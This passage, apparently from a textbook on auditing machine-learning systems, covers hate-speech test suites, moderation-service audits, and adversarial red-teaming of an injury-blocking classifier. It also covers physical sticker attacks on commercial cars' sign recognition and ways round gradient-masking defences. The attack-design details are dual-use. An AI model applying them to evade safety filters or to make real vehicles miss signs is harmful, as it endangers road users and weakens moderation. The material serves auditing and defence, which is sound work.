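Most of the improvement came with the list. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of six. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but another person's later ratings gave nearly identical totals.

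### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote functional tests for hate speech detectors. Each functional test is a set of inputs that checks one specific ability of a model. They define hate speech as abuse that targets people for belonging to a protected group. To choose which abilities to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems penalise people for quoting hateful messages to criticise them.

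Röttger and colleagues kept 29 of 59 candidate abilities to test. They dropped those that depend on context outside the message and those without an agreed label, such as hateful humour. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful messages. The other eleven contain harmless messages that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants". Five trained people labelled each of the 3,901 cases. The researchers removed every case on which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, along with all other cases from the same templates, which left 3,728.

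They ran the tests in December 2020 and January 2021 on two commercial products, Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and SiftNinja, from the company Two Hat. These are some of the results:

| Functional test | Correct label | Perspective, correct | SiftNinja, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 100.0% | 4.5% |
| Hate that uses a slur | Hateful | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | Not hateful | 28.4% | 18.5% |
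| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | Not hateful | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Criticism that quotes hate | Not hateful | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| All hateful cases | Hateful | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All non-hateful cases | Not hateful | 48.2% | 86.6% |

SiftNinja classified every neutral mention correctly, but this is little evidence that it can understand them, because it flagged almost nothing except slurs. Perspective flagged most hate but also most criticism of hate. Its overall accuracy was 76.6%, only 7.8 percentage points higher than flagging every case would have scored. Two research models that Röttger and colleagues trained scored below 68.8%, the accuracy of flagging every case.

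Auditors can also use the tests to compare a model's accuracy across target groups, because the templates differ only in the group they name. Perspective was about 80% accurate for all seven groups. One of the research models was 34.9% accurate on cases about women and around 70% on cases about each of the other groups, a gap that its overall accuracy of 63.2% would have hidden.

### Five moderation services in 2024

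HateCheck's sentences average fewer than nine words, and almost all come from templates. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services, mainly on existing collections of text, some of it written by real users. They had black-box access and sent about five million queries between March and August 2024.

They first measured the share of harmless texts that each service flagged and the share of hateful texts that it missed. Civil Comments consists of long comments with mostly explicit hate, while SBIC focuses on stereotypes and implied hate.

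| Service | Civil Comments, harmless flagged | Civil Comments, hate missed | SBIC, harmless flagged | SBIC, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

All five services missed more of the implied hate. Google's service had a low miss rate on Civil Comments, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. In another collection, ToxiGen, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Only 200 were toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

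Some errors came more from the threshold for flagging text than from the model. On ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written implied hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it scored a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one 82.9% of the time. A customer could catch more of this hate by lowering the threshold, though this would also flag more harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues found that most of the services gave customers little guidance on choosing a threshold.

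In their second experiment, an invariance test, they replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding dominant groups in about 35,000 sentences and compared the scores. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latin American people usually lowered the score slightly. Mislabelled texts can't explain these differences, because the test compares two scores and doesn't use labels.

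In the third experiment, the researchers hid words in misclassified texts to see which had affected the score. Two of the researchers then read 2,014 of the errors and sorted them by cause. Neutral sentences that named a group ranged from 6% of the wrongly flagged texts for Perspective to 27% for Microsoft. Implied hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses across the services. The two readers also disagreed with some of the original labels, so some answers counted as errors in the measured rates were arguably right.

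These figures describe the services as they were in 2024. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active only until 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat either audit on it.

### A filter in the product people use

A moderation service returns scores, and its customers decide what to do with them. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested a finished product in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sending messages through AutoMod, the automatic chat filter of the live-streaming site Twitch. They created private channels so that the public would not see the hateful messages. One bot posted the messages, another recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third received AutoMod's reasons for holding messages back.

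With the relevant filters at their strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of hateful messages, and 6.8% of those in the two collections of implied hate. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages it had missed, AutoMod blocked all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people. Together, these results are good evidence that the filter relies heavily on particular words, though each alone might have another explanation.

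Some messages reached none of the bots. Most of these messages contained specific slurs, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that an earlier Twitch filter removed them. Someone who tested AutoMod in isolation would have missed this extra protection. Twitch also kept banning the bots, and the team needed 30 developer accounts to finish the audit.

### The face classifiers, tested again

Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of face classifiers also used knowledge of the task, to choose whose photographs to test. They compiled portraits of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. In other well-known collections, as few as 5.4% of the faces had darker skin, so errors on those faces hardly affected the overall score.

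Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, 15 months after the original measurements, and added two companies that the first study hadn't named. The classifiers had to label each face as male or female. The gap here is the difference in error rate between the best and worst of four groups, defined by gender and skin type:

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 (points) | Gap, 2018 (points) |
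|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies named in the first study. All three released new versions within seven months of December 2017, when the researchers sent them the results.

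This is better evidence for choosing test groups carefully than for adversarial search. Nobody altered the photographs or picked them because a classifier got them wrong. The result was an ordinary error rate for each group, which a company could reduce by collecting more varied training data. A gradient search would probably have made all of these classifiers get almost any face wrong, so the disparity between groups could have gone unnoticed.

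The comparison doesn't prove that public criticism caused the improvement. Amazon and Kairos have no 2017 figures, so they may have been improving too. The first study explained how to rebuild its collection of portraits, so companies could also have tuned their products to similar ones. IBM's own version of the test counted only the answers in which its classifier was at least 99% confident. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

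### Retraining on the failures people find

Once an audit finds failures, the obvious next step is to add them to the training data. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested how much this helps on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued a story by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character.

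They trained the classifier on excerpts from fan fiction and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it on the results of each:

1. Contractors wrote injurious examples by hand, watching the classifier's score as they typed. They could submit an example once the score fell below 0.05.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier.
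3. Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words, using the classifier's gradients. When they clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements in order of how much they lowered the score.

The tool combined a gradient search with a person's judgement about whether the sentence still described an injury. The researchers then timed how long contractors needed, on average, to find one adversarial example:

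| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining roughly doubled the time attackers needed in both cases. An attacker with the tool still needed only 26 minutes against the retrained classifier, not much longer than an unaided attacker had needed against the original.

On ordinary story continuations, retraining made no measurable difference. The original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious examples, and so did the final one. With so few misses, the test couldn't have detected even a halving of the error rate. All versions kept the miss rate this low by blocking about a quarter of harmless continuations. Their thresholds were around 0.002, about 25 times stricter than the 0.05 that contractors had to beat during the training rounds, so the finished filter would have blocked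 some of the "failures" used for retraining.

The remaining failures seemed milder. One of the worst examples against the original classifier revealed that a character had only one hand left, while one against the final version only implied that a character's father had died. But one researcher rated the examples, and there were ten per classifier. Members of the research team who used the tool still found examples of direct injury that the contractors had missed, by trying different strategies. The 26 minutes therefore depends on the contractors' skill as well as the classifier's robustness.

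Retraining a classifier on a test's examples also makes the test unreliable. A moderation company could add HateCheck's templates to its training data and pass every test, while its classifier still flagged criticism of hate that was worded differently. An auditor who returns after retraining needs new examples, preferably from people who didn't write the first set.

### What the experts leave out

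Experts can only test what they think of. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one of their tests shows that a model lacks a particular weakness but doesn't prove a general ability. Their tests cover seven protected groups and leave out images, conversations and humour. Tests that work well in one language may also not suit another. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages but drops those for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

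Templates also produce sentences that few people would write. The average text in Civil Comments has 48 words, more than five times the HateCheck average. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used language models to write more varied cases and another model to check them, and uncovered weaknesses that the original templates would have missed. *PersonaHate* (2026) gave eight language models 2,285 personas and had them write hate speech against 34 groups. It used the results to retrain detectors as well as to test them, and measured the retrained detectors on four outside collections so that they weren't tested on the material they had learned from.

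A test suite can have realistic sentences and still contain each type of case in unrealistic proportions. HateCheck devotes more than a quarter of its harmless cases to criticism of hate, where Perspective did very badly, and less than a tenth to harmless swearing, where it was 98% accurate. A developer who ranked problems by these pass rates would work on criticism first. On real tweets, however, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that AI detectors' wrong flags came mainly from offensive language that didn't target a protected group. Such messages made up 38% of the tweets with hate scores in the top 0.5%. The study tested different detectors, so Perspective may not have had the same problem, but the result shows why developers shouldn't set priorities by pass rates alone. An auditor can run the same detector on the functional tests and on a representative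 sample of messages, as *HateDay* (2024) does with tweets from a single day.

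## Checking that a finding is a real error of the deployed system

Gradient searches, simulators and expert templates all produce inputs on which the model's answer differs from the expected one. Until someone has checked such an input, it is only a candidate failure. It makes sense to run the cheapest checks first, so that few candidates need a test drive. Suppose a search on the carmaker's sign classifier produces 200 candidates (all the counts here are invented):

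| Check | What the auditor does | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| The input is valid | Asks people whether the picture shows a road sign at all | 170 |
| The label still holds | Asks people who haven't seen the original to name the sign | 120 |
| The error repeats | Tries the same sticker at other distances, angles and light levels | 90 |
| It survives the input channel | Prints the sticker and films it with the car's own camera and software | 35 |
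| It changes what the product does | Drives the car past the sign | 4 |

The 35 failures are real errors of the classifier as installed, and 4 of them are also errors of the car. The audit report should give both numbers, because a change to another component could turn some of the other 31 into errors of the car.

### Whether people still see the expected label

Most automatic tools alter an image with a known label, on the assumption that the label will still apply. Riccio and Tonella tested that assumption in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022). They call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the available labels. A handwritten 5 that a tool has changed into a 6 is valid by this definition, but its correct label is now "6", so a classifier that answers "6" is right.

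The researchers compared five tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal numbers a generative model uses to draw a picture. DeepJanus redraws the outline of a digit. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits and 100 of photographed house numbers, all of which were supposed to show a 5. Every tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified images of pizza. The researchers recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two people judged whether each image was valid, and the researchers discarded the images on which the two disagreed.

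| Tool | Handwritten digits: valid, label kept | House numbers: valid, label kept | Pizza: valid, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

The second figure in each pair is a share of the valid images. On house numbers, only 38% of valid images kept their label on average. Sinvad did especially badly. The assessors agreed on 74 of its 100 house-number images and considered 67 of them valid, but only about six of the valid ones still showed a 5. Reporting all 100 as classifier errors would therefore have been wrong in most cases.

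These percentages could easily differ for other images. The house-number photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and the assessors disagreed about a quarter to a third of them. The discarded images were presumably the least clear, so the published shares probably make the tools look somewhat better than they are. The study also used only one digit and one kind of food.

Riccio and Tonella also tried two programs that check validity by measuring how closely an image resembles the classifier's training data. Their results matched people's judgments 78% of the time. Both programs accepted every pizza image, including some of Sinvad's that people saw as a jumble of parts. They rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, which were black and white, although people could read most of them. Neither program checks the label, so an image of a 5 that has been changed into an ordinary 1 would pass.

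Better image generators have only partly solved the problem. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search with three kinds of generative model, including the text-to-image system Stable Diffusion, and had 364 people judge the results in pairs. Here are their counts, added up across the three models and two sizes of change:

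| Task | Misclassified images | Confirmed valid | Confirmed valid with label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 338 | 203 | 103 (30%) |
| House numbers | 379 | 132 | 54 (14%) |
| Small colour photographs | 351 | 173 | 84 (24%) |
| Teddy bears | 371 | 320 | 149 (40%) |
| Pizza | 380 | 349 | 244 (64%) |
| All | 1,819 | 1,177 | 634 (35%) |

The assessors therefore confirmed about a third of the apparent failures. The true share may be higher, because the unconfirmed images include those on which the two people disagreed. Stable Diffusion had the highest share confirmed, at 41%, but even its realistic pictures often no longer showed the intended object. People judged 161 of its 173 misclassified teddy-bear images valid, but only 85 of those still showed a teddy bear.

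A second model can help sort candidate findings. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) compares an object detector with seven people on 699 generated images. The detector agreed with the people on 521 (75%). It passed 79 images that lacked the labelled object and rejected 99 that contained it. An auditor could use such a detector to decide which candidates people should look at first, but it makes too many mistakes to confirm findings by itself. Auditors also need to sample the rejected images, because a detector may miss an object for the same reason the classifier under test misreads it.

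### Whether the error repeats

Sending the same file to the same model twice will usually give the same answer, so getting the same error again is weak confirmation. A more useful repeat test varies the conditions that will vary in use. For a road sign, that means taking new photographs from different distances, at different angles and in different light. The carmaker's specification requires the error to appear in at least eight of ten such photographs.

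A few repetitions leave a lot of uncertainty. If a sticker fools the car on half of all passes, it has a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row and the same chance of failing three times in a row. A sticker that works 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing all three trials. The earlier track tests of a self-driving car had the same problem, since one of the simulated failures recurred in only two of four runs.

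The auditor should also repeat the test with the unaltered input. If the car misses an ordinary stop sign at 40 metres, its failure to see the stickered one at that distance isn't evidence that the sticker is harmful or harmless.

### Whether it survives the camera and preprocessing

A change to an image file has to survive several steps before it can affect a product that uses a camera. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, describe these steps for two small robot cars. The camera takes a picture of 640 by 480 pixels. The software keeps the bottom half, shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels and adjusts the brightness values before passing it to the network. Each pixel the network receives corresponds to about three camera pixels, so resizing may blur or remove a fine pattern.

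The researchers inserted their gradient attacks after these steps, assuming that an intruder already controlled the car's software. The attacks changed the steering of a real car, which confirms the failure for that threat model but not for a printed pattern. Some of the steering error could have come from late commands, because the car's computer had to calculate the multi-step attack while driving, which slowed its processing. In another experiment, they projected false lane lines onto the track. The camera captured these lines like any other part of the scene, and they caused large steering errors with almost no extra computation.

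*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that printed attacks usually need much larger changes than digital ones, because the pattern has to keep working despite changes in light and angle and the limits of the camera. Designers of such attacks penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce and optimise the pattern over many simulated viewing conditions. The paper's patches, which follow the edge of a traffic sign, fooled research models up to 90% of the time.

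Even a very high success rate may apply only to narrow conditions. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) painted signs with transparent fluorescent ink that shows up under an ultraviolet lamp. They report a 98.31% success rate in low light, tested on ten research models. An auditor who confirmed this attack at dusk would have a real finding, but would need another test to learn whether the attack also works at noon.

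### Published sign attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, applied the last check to published attacks. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

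Wang and colleagues chose three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that put patches on a sign to hide it from a detector. Other researchers had already shown that each could transfer to a model it wasn't designed for. None of the teams that designed the attacks had published their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with the original teams' advice. On the original research models, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (published rate 63.5%), SIB 84.5% (published rate 60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (published rate 98.8%).

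The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they made each attack once with each of two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Two cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, including one car that could do both. The researchers tested each of these five functions with six combinations of attack and surrogate, for a total of 30 tests.

The researchers put the printed signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They started each run about 50 metres away and drove past at 5 mph, the site's speed limit, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it. The car had to display a stop sign at some point before passing it, and a speed limit as it passed the sign, because these cars don't display a new limit until then.

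Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any of the three runs. The other two, RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLO v5, succeeded in all three. Both hid the stop sign from the car the researchers call C2, which recognises both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%. FTE, which had the highest published rate, did not work on any of the cars.

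Some of the gap between the two averages, 51.6% and 6.67%, comes from Wang and colleagues' stricter definition of success. The original papers mostly tested whether a detector missed the sign in individual video frames. Wang and colleagues tested whether the car displayed the sign at the right time, which is closer to what a driver would notice.

The 6.67% is also an average over attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works. One of the five functions was vulnerable, as was one of the four cars. In all six runs with the two successful patches, C2 failed to display the stop sign, and Wang and colleagues reported this to its manufacturer.

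### Why one detection can defeat a hiding attack

The researchers' main explanation is that many cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. To test this, they parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds in every trial. Ordinary object tracking usually loses an object within three seconds.

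If a car works this way, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign, because a single detection is enough to store it. An attack that makes the car see a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are n such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p. If the moments are independent, then

P(the real sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(a false sign appears at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

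With n = 20 and p = 0.9, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To raise that to 90%, an attacker would need p = 0.995. The false sign fails to appear only if the attack fails 20 times in a row, which at p = 0.9 has a probability of 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Even at p = 0.1, the false sign would appear about 88% of the time.

Assuming independence is convenient but unrealistic, because successive frames are almost identical and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If each attack either worked at all 20 moments or failed at all 20, both kinds would succeed 90% of the time. On a real car, hiding would probably succeed between 12% and 90% of the time.

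Success can also depend heavily on distance. An attack that always works beyond 15 metres and never works closer might have an average success rate of 50%, but it would never keep a sign hidden for the whole approach. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the success rates for successive stretches of road, with an exponent that allows for the car's speed and how long it needs to store a sign. They recalculated the three attacks on the research models they were designed for, using white-box access:

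| Attack | Average success at hiding the sign in single frames | Estimated success at hiding it for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has a version that makes a false stop sign appear. In single frames, it succeeded only about a third as often as the hiding version, but with sign memory included, its estimated success rate rose to 87.6%. A developer who relied on frame-by-frame rates would have thought the hiding attack more dangerous.

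However, sign memory can't explain all the results from the car park. C1, the only car that didn't keep signs in memory, detected the stop sign despite all six attacks. Two attacks hid stop signs from C2, even though it did keep them in memory. The surrogates may have been a poor match for the models in most of the cars. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor, and they couldn't inspect the software.

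The slow driving also made it harder to hide the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car tried to detect the sign once per second and the attack had a 90% chance of succeeding each time, the sign would stay hidden for the whole 50 metres about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 66% of the time at 30 mph. Some of the attacks that failed in the car park might have worked on a road.

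The definition of success also leaves out late detections. If the car first displays a stop sign from 5 metres away, the attack counts as a failure, although a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. A better definition for a safety audit would also count an attack as successful if the car displays the sign too late to stop for it.

The tests didn't cover attacks that make the car mistake one sign for another, such as the carmaker's worry that a stop sign could be misread as a speed limit. If the car keeps its first reading of a sign in memory, such an attack has to work from far away, but if later readings replace the first, a speed-limit reading close to the sign would matter most. An auditor would need to find out which rule the car follows before choosing the distances to test.

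### Whether a detector error changes how the car drives

A sign displayed on the dashboard is only one output of a driving system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with the same lead researcher, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from a detector make a self-driving car run through them. The researchers printed full-size signs for five pairings of attack and detector, filmed them outdoors from between 4 and 45 metres away, and measured how often each detector found them. Then they made a simulated car miss the stop sign at the same rates. The car also had a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, and planning and control software.

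The attacks made the detectors miss the stop sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases, but the car never ran one. The researchers made ten runs for each pairing at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. In every run, the tracker picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one of the detectors still found the attacked sign 90.4% of the time at 15 to 20 metres.

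The 71.2% average was misleading even as a measure of the detector. It was for YOLO v2, which never detected an untouched stop sign from more than 20 metres away, and it counts those distances as almost complete successes for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the untouched one. Averaged over all distances, the attack reduced detection only from about 34% to 29%. A comparison with the untouched sign would have shown this before anyone ran a simulation.

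Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole car. They concentrated on the distances between where a detector first sees the sign and where braking becomes too late. They also adjusted the mix of sign sizes to match what a camera records on a real approach. In the combinations they report, the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign rose from zero to around 70% on average, ranging from 10% to 100%. The simulated tracker dropped signs fairly quickly, so these attacks might succeed less often on a car that tracks signs for longer.

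Some unmodified attacks also changed how the car drove. A printed pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version in about 82%. The results also depended on the settings of other components. With one pair of tracker settings, an unmodified stop-sign attack made the car drive past the sign in 50% of runs when it braked gently, but in none when it braked hard. A developer who made the braking gentler for comfort could therefore make a harmless detector error dangerous without changing the detector.

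Other components may give less protection in systems that use one network to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked the cameras of two such systems in the CARLA simulator with blur, coloured stripes and false objects. Driving scores fell by up to 99%, although the other sensors still worked. The score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that stopped after a few metres would also score close to zero, so a large drop doesn't necessarily mean a crash. The tests used only one route of 1.1 kilometres.

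*ReasonBreak* (2026) studies attacks on newer driving models that produce written reasoning along with a planned path. The effect of an attack on safety depended on the model and the type of incident. Occasionally an attack reduced incidents of one type, because a car that was already about to fail failed in a different way instead. Auditors therefore need to compare complete runs with and without the attack and count every type of incident.

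A product may also have separate safety systems. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to their cars. They falsified the network's output, such as its estimate of the distance to the car ahead, rather than showing it a patch. They tested this with automatic emergency braking switched off, with braking that relied on the same false estimate, and with braking that had its own sensor. They conclude that an independent sensor is critical. Attacks on steering remained hard to counter, though very alert drivers prevented more accidents. This method shows what happens after a perception error but not how often a real patch would cause one, so it can't replace the camera check.

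### What failed transfer attacks leave open

The 28 failed combinations are weak evidence that the cars are safe from stickers, because Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew nothing about the cars' models and never adjusted a patch after seeing it fail. As the earlier transfer experiments on photographs showed, an attack can fail because the surrogate is a poor match for the target, even if the target isn't robust.

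The redesigned stop-sign attacks support this reply. The same kinds of patch that had never made the simulated car run a stop sign often did so once the researchers took braking distances and tracking into account. An attacker could also buy or rent the car, extract its software, or try one patch after another and watch the dashboard. Testing 14 signs three times each took the researchers more than two hours per car, or about three minutes a pass. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would take around two days of continuous driving, which is slow but feasible for a determined attacker.

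Better access to the detector doesn't guarantee a successful attack on the car. Even with white-box access to the research models, two of the three hiding attacks had an estimated success rate below 7% once Wang and colleagues included the car's memory of signs it had detected. An attacker would also need to know how the car stores signs and when it has to brake. An attacker who knew this could instead make false signs appear, which sign memory makes easier.

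The failed combinations are still evidence against a narrower claim, that anyone can download a published method, print a patch and hide signs from most cars. To test a claim about better-informed attackers, the auditor would need the manufacturer to provide access to the installed model and the car's rules for tracking, memory and braking. The auditor could then use these to design patches, print the most effective ones and repeat the drives.

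## Checking that the search was strong enough

Researchers who design defences against adversarial examples have often concluded that a classifier was robust when their search was too weak to find its failures. After they published high robust accuracies, other researchers attacked the same models within the same budgets and lowered the figures, sometimes to zero. Auditors can learn from these cases how searches fail and how to notice when they do.

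### Too few steps, or the wrong loss

The simplest mistake is to stop the search early. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image networks with gradient searches of 10 and 200 steps, using the same perturbation budget. Of the images ViT-B/16 had classified correctly before the attack, it still classified 60.1% correctly after the 10-step search, but only 8.4% after the 200-step search. Between the two searches, this share fell by at least 20 percentage points for 17 of the networks, but by only 2.0 for DINO ViT-S/16.

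The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict which networks would collapse (the rank correlation was −0.006). The longer search took 41 hours of processor time for the whole collection and the shorter one about two, so an auditor with many models may want to choose which ones to search thoroughly. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing by how much further ten steps reduce the correct category's lead than one step does. The 11 networks with the largest values were all among the 17 that collapsed. Choosing 11 by survival rate found only 5 of the 17, about as many as a random choice would.

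The choice of loss can also make a search too weak. In the worst case that Croce and Hein found, a defended model was still 89.48% accurate after a search with the usual loss, but 0% accurate after one with a loss based on the model's scores.

Some losses reward the wrong result. Suppose a system has a detector that rejects suspicious images, so the tester needs an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. The tester adds the wrong category's lead to the detector's approval score, which is negative when the detector rejects an image. An image with a lead of 5 and an approval of −2 gets a total of 3, while one with a lead of 1 and an approval of 1 gets only 2. The search therefore favors the first image, even though the system rejects it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found this kind of mistake in many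 published tests. More steps can't correct it, because the image with the highest total may still be one the detector rejects. The tester could instead use the lower of the lead and the approval score as the loss.

### Gradient masking in one dimension

Gradient masking occurs when a classifier's gradients don't lead to the adversarial examples that exist nearby. Suppose a classifier reads a single brightness value x, and the correct category's lead is

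lead(x) = 2 × (0.58 − x)

The original input is x = 0.50 and the budget is 0.10, so the tester can choose any value from 0.40 to 0.60. Values above 0.58 cause an error. The slope is −2 everywhere, so a gradient search increases x and soon finds a value above 0.58.

The developer now adds a defence that rounds x to the nearest tenth before classifying it, which turns the lead into a step function:

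| x | Lead without rounding | Slope | Lead with rounding | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.16 | −2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.54 | 0.08 | −2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0.04 | −2 | −0.04 (error) | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.04 (error) | −2 | −0.04 (error) | 0 |

A gradient search that starts at 0.50 finds a slope of zero and stays there, so the tester records the classifier as robust. But the defence has made the classifier worse, because every value between 0.55 and 0.60 now causes an error, which is a quarter of the allowed range instead of a tenth. Random guessing would probably find an error within three tries, but it rarely works on a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, so masking is much harder to notice there.

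*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) shows how to get round a defence like this. The tester keeps the rounding when checking the classifier's answer but leaves it out when calculating the gradient. The slope is then −2 again, and steps of 0.02 take the search to 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, where the rounded classifier makes an error.

They identified three causes of masking in published defences, each with its own remedy:

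| Cause | What the defence does | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding | Replaces that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient |
| Random gradients | Transforms each input at random | Averages the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | Passes the input through a very long chain of calculations | Searches only among inputs that the chain would leave unchanged |

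### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. The researchers used the same data and budgets as each original claim and ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps, as needed.

Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh, which kept 55% accuracy. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, or training on adversarial examples. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and the researchers found no sign of gradient masking in it. The other kept 15%.

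### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning it for each model. Their AutoAttack combines four searches with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD with the usual loss and 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a loss based on the scores, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong categories with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, also aimed at nine categories in turn.
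4. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

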